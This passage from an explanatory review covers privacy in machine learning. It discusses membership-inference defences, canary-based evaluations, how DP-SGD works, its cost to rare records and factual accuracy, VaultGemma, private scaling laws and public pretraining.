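| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 70.6 → 67.6 | 54.5 → 51.0 | 56.4 |

The defence reduced leakage, since the gap narrowed on all four classifiers, and it lowered accuracy by one to four points, which Nasr and colleagues describe as negligible. They also describe the remaining leakage as close to random guessing, but their attacker network's low accuracy greatly overstates the protection. The simple attack beats the network in every row, although the network had all the information it needed to copy that attack.

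The defence may also reduce accuracy more than it appears to. On Purchase-100, it used 20,000 reference records, as many as were in the training set. Without the defence, a developer could have trained the classifier on those records too, which would probably have made it more accurate. With only 1,000 reference records, test accuracy was 80.0%, but the attacker network's accuracy rose to 59.2%.

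On the same data, a small penalty on large weights raised test accuracy from 80.1% to 81.3% and reduced the attack's accuracy from 67.6% to 60%. A penalty strong enough to reduce the attack's accuracy to 50.6% cut test accuracy to 32.1%. Adversarial regularisation reached the same attack accuracy while keeping test accuracy at 70.1%.

### Testing defences on the most exposed records

*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) tested five other defences that offer no privacy guarantees. The paper left out adversarial regularisation because earlier work had already circumvented it.

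Their main criticism is that earlier tests averaged over the whole dataset. Even the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate is such an average, because it measures the share of all members that an attack identifies. A "defence" that revealed whether one particular person was in the training data, and nothing else, would look almost perfectly private in a test on 50,000 people.

Aerni and colleagues therefore added 500 canaries to CIFAR-10, choosing images that each defence was likely to protect badly. For most defences these were mislabelled photographs. They trained 64 networks per defence, each with a random half of the canaries, and adapted LiRA where a defence interfered with it. The last two columns give the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

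| Defence | Test accuracy (%) | Ordinary images found (%) | Canaries found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1 | 13.4 | 100.0 |
| HAMP (randomises the reported confidence) | 88.0 | 2.1 | 28.5 |
| RelaxLoss (stops the training loss falling too low) | 88.6 | 2.2 | 74.1 |
| SELENA (learns from networks that did not train on the record) | 92.9 | 6.8 | 52.7 |
| Self-supervised learning, SimCLR version | 88.1 | 5.8 | 40.6 |
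| Distillation through synthetic images | 91.8 | 1.3 | 72.2 |
| DP-SGD, medium accuracy | 88.3 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| DP-SGD, high accuracy | 91.1 | 2.2 | 9.5 |
| DP-SGD, very high accuracy | 91.8 | 4.8 | 63.2 |

In distillation through synthetic images, a teacher network trains on the private photographs, and a student network then learns from the teacher's answers to artificial images. The student still picks up what the teacher memorised, even though it never processes a private photograph. When tested on ordinary images, this method looked safer than any other defence without a privacy guarantee, but it exposed 72% of the canaries.

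SELENA fails to prevent leakage because of near-duplicates. It trains 25 networks on overlapping parts of the data, and the final network learns each record's label only from networks that didn't train on that record. Suppose the dataset contains a photograph of a bird mislabelled "airplane" and a second, nearly identical photograph. Some of the networks that answer for the second photograph trained on the first, so they pass the first photograph's wrong label on to the final network.

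DP-SGD leaked much less at similar accuracy, even though its noise was too weak for a meaningful privacy guarantee, with epsilon above 3,000 for the medium version and above 100 million for the high-accuracy one. Part of its advantage may come from a better training recipe. The DP-SGD networks were trained by averaging over several altered copies of each image, while HAMP and RelaxLoss used their original recipes, without augmentation. The experiments also cover only CIFAR-10. Still, the differences on the canaries are large, and a new defence should have to beat this baseline.

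### How DP-SGD works

DP-SGD changes ordinary training in two places: it limits how much each record can move the weights, and it hides what remains under random noise. De, Berrada and colleagues (2022), in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, describe the procedure as follows:

1. **Sample.** Draw a random batch of about $B$ records from the $N$ in the dataset.
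2. **Clip.** Calculate each record's gradient $g_i$, which is the direction and size of the change that record calls for. If its length exceeds a limit $C$, shrink it to $C$. With a limit of 1, a gradient of length 10 becomes one tenth as long, and a gradient of length 0.5 stays the same.
3. **Add noise.** Average the clipped gradients and add a random number to every coordinate. The *noise multiplier* $\sigma$ sets the amount.
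4. **Update.** Move the weights by a step of size $\eta$:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\left(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i}\text{clip}_C(g_i) + \frac{\sigma C}{B}\,\xi\right), \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

5. **Account.** Add up the privacy loss over all the steps to get epsilon.

Software called a *privacy accountant* then calculates epsilon. Epsilon rises with the number of training steps and falls with more noise. It also falls when each batch contains a smaller share of the dataset, because any one record is then less likely to be used in a given step. Developers usually choose epsilon first, then calculate how much noise they need.

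Published values of epsilon can overstate how private a model is. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, point out that most implementations shuffle the data into batches but calculate epsilon as if they had sampled each record independently. The provable guarantee for shuffling is weaker. De and colleagues say they didn't count the privacy loss from trying many training settings on the same data.

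Larger batches greatly reduce the noise in each update. VaultGemma, Google's privately trained language model, used a noise multiplier of 0.61 and batches of about 518,000 sequences. Across the model's billion weights, the noise in each update had a total length of about 4% of the clipping limit. With the same noise multiplier and batches of 1,000, the noise would have been about 19 times the limit, which is the maximum length of the averaged gradient.

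### Why rare records lose most

Suppose a batch of 10,000 records contains 1,000 with a common pattern and one with a rare pattern. If each record's gradient is clipped to a length of 1, the records with the common pattern can shift the summed gradient by up to 1,000, while the record with the rare pattern can shift it by only 1. With a noise multiplier of 1, the noise added to the sum has a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. This noise barely affects the common pattern but makes the rare one hard to detect.

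Clipping makes this worse as training continues. The model soon gets the common records right, so their gradients become too small to be clipped. The rare record still has a high loss and a large gradient, and clipping removes most of that gradient.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, analyse this mathematically for a simple two-layer network. Each record has one part that is the same for its whole class and another containing individual details. The details also follow patterns particular to the class, so memorising them can help with unusual new records. For class $k$, the theory includes a clipping factor

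$$\Lambda_k = \frac{C}{\|u_k\| + \|A_k\|_F}$$

where $\|u_k\|$ is the strength of the shared feature and $\|A_k\|_F$ measures the size of the details. This factor measures how much clipping slows the memorisation of details, and a value of 1 means that it doesn't slow it at all. With a limit of 1 and a shared feature of strength 2, the factor is 0.2 for a class whose details have size 3, and 0.1 for a class whose details have size 8. Clipping therefore cuts memorisation to about a fifth of its normal speed for the less varied class, and to about a tenth for the more varied one.

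In this theory, clipping also slows the learning of the shared feature, so the added noise explains much of the extra harm to rare records. A shared feature lies in a single direction, while the details are spread over many dimensions, and noise disturbs all of them. The bound on test error for long-tailed records contains a noise term that grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. The corresponding term for ordinary records doesn't. (Both are upper bounds, so comparing them doesn't strictly prove that the real errors differ in this way.)

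Zhang and colleagues trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, both without differential privacy and with it at $\varepsilon = 8$. They ranked the test images from typical to unusual by how much each added to the variety of its class. Accuracy was nearly the same on typical and unusual images without differential privacy, but significantly lower on the unusual ones with it. They also cite a 2019 experiment by Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov, in which private training reduced accuracy more for minority groups. An average loss of two or three points can therefore hide a much larger loss for the people a dataset represents least.

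### A language model trained privately from the start

*VaultGemma* shows how much accuracy differentially private training loses at the scale of a billion parameters. The model was trained with epsilon at most 2, and the paper compares its scores with those of two models trained without differential privacy, the recent Gemma 3 1B and the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
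|---|---|---|---|
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.16 | 49.28 | – |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

The VaultGemma team concludes that models trained privately today perform about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. Some of the difference between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 comes from VaultGemma's use of the older Gemma 2 architecture and data rather than from private training.

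The loss varies greatly between tests. The first three are multiple choice, so a model can score 25% or 33% by guessing. Once the score expected from guessing is subtracted from both models' results, VaultGemma kept about 80% of Gemma 3's score on SIQA and 58% on ARC-Easy, but only 28% on TriviaQA. A model can learn some grammar and everyday reasoning from nearly every document, but the answer to a trivia question may appear in only a handful, and DP-SGD is designed to limit what a model can learn from so few.

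The guarantee covers a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person or even a document. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and a long document fills several sequences. For one sequence, an attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can find at most about 0.74% of members. For seven copies, epsilon can reach 14, which raises the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ from 7.4 to 1.2 million, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing. Actual leakage may be far lower than the proven bound, as the absence of any detected memorisation suggests, but someone whose address appears in several documents can't rely on the stated epsilon.

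### Private training and false statements

A model may still generate claims about a fact it has failed to learn. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-J on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles that weren't in its earlier training data. They then had it write articles from the titles and used another model to check each claim against the original article. The table shows the average percentage of claims that were correct.

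| Model | Articles about AI | Articles about science |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| Fine-tuned with $\varepsilon = 16$ | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| Fine-tuned with $\varepsilon = 8$ | 31.6 | 53.5 |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised the score on the AI articles by 4.8 points, while private fine-tuning with $\varepsilon = 16$ raised it by only 0.9. At $\varepsilon = 8$ the score was slightly below the original model's, though the difference could be due to chance. Private fine-tuning therefore mostly failed to add new knowledge, but Ramesh and colleagues found no significant damage to GPT-J's existing knowledge.

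Human checkers also rated the private model as less accurate. In the better articles, they judged 43% of its claims true, compared with 51% for the ordinary model. The original articles supported 32% of the private model's claims, compared with 54% of the ordinary model's.

A developer could easily miss this, because the private models often had lower perplexity on the real articles than the ordinary model, which is normally a sign of better prediction. But they also spread their probability over more possible next words. Although that does little harm when several words would be acceptable, it makes mistakes more likely in dates and names, which usually have only one correct value.

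VaultGemma had the same problem. On AI articles, 43.2% of its claims were correct, compared with 51.9% for Gemma 3 1B. On science articles it scored 39.5%, almost the same as GPT-2's 39.1%, even though those articles didn't exist when GPT-2 was trained and were probably in VaultGemma's training data.

In a further experiment, Ramesh and colleagues invented facts and varied how often each one appeared in the training data for a small GPT-2 model. Without private training, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes. At $\varepsilon = 30$, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass. At $\varepsilon = 13$ or below, the model learned none of them, even after 900 appearances. The experiment was very small, with five facts at each frequency, and a larger dataset with larger batches would lower these thresholds.

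### Larger batches and more data

DP-SGD adds noise once per batch, so doubling the batch size halves the noise in the average gradient. But a larger batch includes a larger share of the dataset, which raises epsilon unless the dataset grows too. To find how best to balance these quantities, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 noise levels, then used the results to predict the loss for other combinations of model size, data, computation and epsilon.

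Suppose a developer has a training budget of $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the budget fixes the product of the number of parameters and the number of training tokens.

| | Best model size | Tokens processed | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without privacy | about 10 billion parameters | about 170 billion | about 17 |
| With differential privacy | about 100 million parameters | about 17 trillion | about 170,000 |

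The private model is a hundred times smaller and processes a hundred times as much text. This prediction is for a dataset of 100 million records of 512 tokens each, so training would pass over every record more than 300 times. That much repetition would cause severe memorisation in ordinary training, but here the privacy accountant includes every pass in epsilon.

More computation eventually stops helping. With 100 million records and $\varepsilon = 1$, McKenna and colleagues found little benefit beyond about $10^{20}$ operations. Improving the model then requires more data or a weaker privacy guarantee. They estimate that training a billion-parameter model well would take records from a billion people, with $\varepsilon$ around 10. The VaultGemma team later used an adapted version of these scaling laws to predict its model's final loss to within 1%.

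Better training methods also improve accuracy. De and colleagues raised the best CIFAR-10 accuracy at $\varepsilon = 8$ from 71.7% to 81.4% without extra data. They used larger batches and networks better suited to private training, and averaged each image's gradient over several altered copies before clipping it. Averaging makes the gradient more useful without increasing the image's maximum influence, so it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. De and colleagues also found that removing regularisation usually helped. A privately trained network has trouble fitting even its training data, so overfitting is rarely its main problem.

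### Starting from public data

Pretraining on public data narrows the gap far more. The developer first trains a network without privacy on data that nobody needs to protect, then uses DP-SGD to fine-tune it on the sensitive records. The network already recognises general features, so the private stage has much less to learn. De and colleagues report these accuracies, in percent:

| Private dataset | $\varepsilon$ | No pretraining | Public pretraining |
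|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 56.8 | 94.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 81.4 | 96.7 |
| ImageNet | 8 | 32.4 | 86.7 |

The pretrained ImageNet network reached 88.5% accuracy when fine-tuned without privacy. Fine-tuning it with differential privacy lowered accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points at $\varepsilon = 8$, and by 4.7 points at $\varepsilon = 0.5$.

Protecting only part of the data can also keep the loss of accuracy small. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) reports almost no loss of accuracy from privately fine-tuning language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. The privacy guarantee covers only those choices, not the text the model was originally trained on.

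Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Position*, object to calling a model private when only its fine-tuning is private. People post contact details for one purpose without agreeing to others, and sometimes a third party uploads information about them without their knowledge. A model can memorise this information during pretraining, and private fine-tuning won't remove it. If someone asked why a "private" model revealed their data, the developer would have to admit that they didn't consider that data worth protecting.

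Tramèr and colleagues also doubt that the accuracy figures apply to sensitive data. Every class in CIFAR-10 has an identical counterpart in ImageNet, so a network pretrained on ImageNet has already learned what cats and airplanes look like. Medical images are much rarer on the web. Without fine-tuning, BASIC-L, a large image model trained on web data, scored only 59.6% on one medical dataset, slightly better than guessing. Fine-tuning can sometimes close such a gap, but they want researchers to test this on data that people would want to keep private.

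The largest pretrained models also can't run on a phone or laptop, so people may have to send their private data to a company to use a "private" model. Smaller models have since improved, which weakens this objection, but the objection about web data remains strong. The formal guarantee for the fine-tuning records is sound, but a developer should state which data it covers. Pretraining on carefully selected text, or on data from people who have agreed to its use, would address much of the problem but might provide less of the benefit.

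### Is the cost inherent?

Some of the accuracy loss under differential privacy is unavoidable. Differential privacy caps every record's memorisation score, so a private learner can't reliably fit a record that is the only one of its kind. In Feldman's example with 50,000 kinds and ten classes, guessing the labels of records whose kind appears only once in the training data lowers accuracy by about seven percentage points. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the cap on membership advantage means that any private learner must lose at least 6.6 of those points. At $\varepsilon = 2$, the minimum loss is about one point. Real private learners may lose more, as the lower bounds for convex problems suggest.

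The experiments by Aerni and colleagues are also consistent with an inherent trade-off. When they raised DP-SGD's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.1% to 91.8%, the share of canaries found rose from 9.5% to 63.2%. SELENA reached 92.9% but exposed more than half of its canaries. Aerni and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that no method can combine very high accuracy with strong privacy on this dataset without using public data. Many of the canaries had wrong labels, and memorising wrong labels doesn't improve accuracy, so a learner that could recognise them might do better.

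Ertan and van Dijk prove a limit on DP-SGD itself. If training makes one pass over shuffled data in $M$ steps, then either the noise multiplier is at least

$$\sigma \ge \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\ln M}}$$

or a worst-case attacker can achieve a substantial membership advantage. For 1,000 steps, the choice is between a noise multiplier of at least 0.27 and an advantage of at least 0.45. More steps hardly help, since even a million only lower the minimum to 0.19. In their experiments, noise at these levels significantly reduced accuracy. However, the theorem limits the noise multiplier and not accuracy, and a developer with enough data can use larger batches to reduce the effect of the same noise.

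There is also strong evidence that present methods cause part of the accuracy loss. De and colleagues gained almost ten points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the same dataset and nearly the same epsilon, so that part of the earlier loss can't have been inherent. McKenna and colleagues found that well-chosen settings could reduce computation by a factor of 5 to 100 for similar accuracy and privacy.

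The proofs may also require more noise than is needed against real attackers. They assume an attacker who can see every noisy update during training, and Ertan and van Dijk attribute their limit to this assumption, not to the algorithm. Most real attackers see only the finished model. One such attack on the medium-accuracy DP-SGD network exposed 2.7% of canaries at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which would be possible with an epsilon as low as 3.3, while the network's formal epsilon was above 3,000. The attack gives only a lower bound, so the right epsilon for this kind of attacker could be anywhere between these two values.

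A tighter proof of privacy against attackers who see only the finished model could let developers use less noise and keep more accuracy. But it wouldn't help a model learn a fact that appears in only one record, because a guarantee strong enough to hide whether that record was in the training data also prevents the model from reliably learning the fact.
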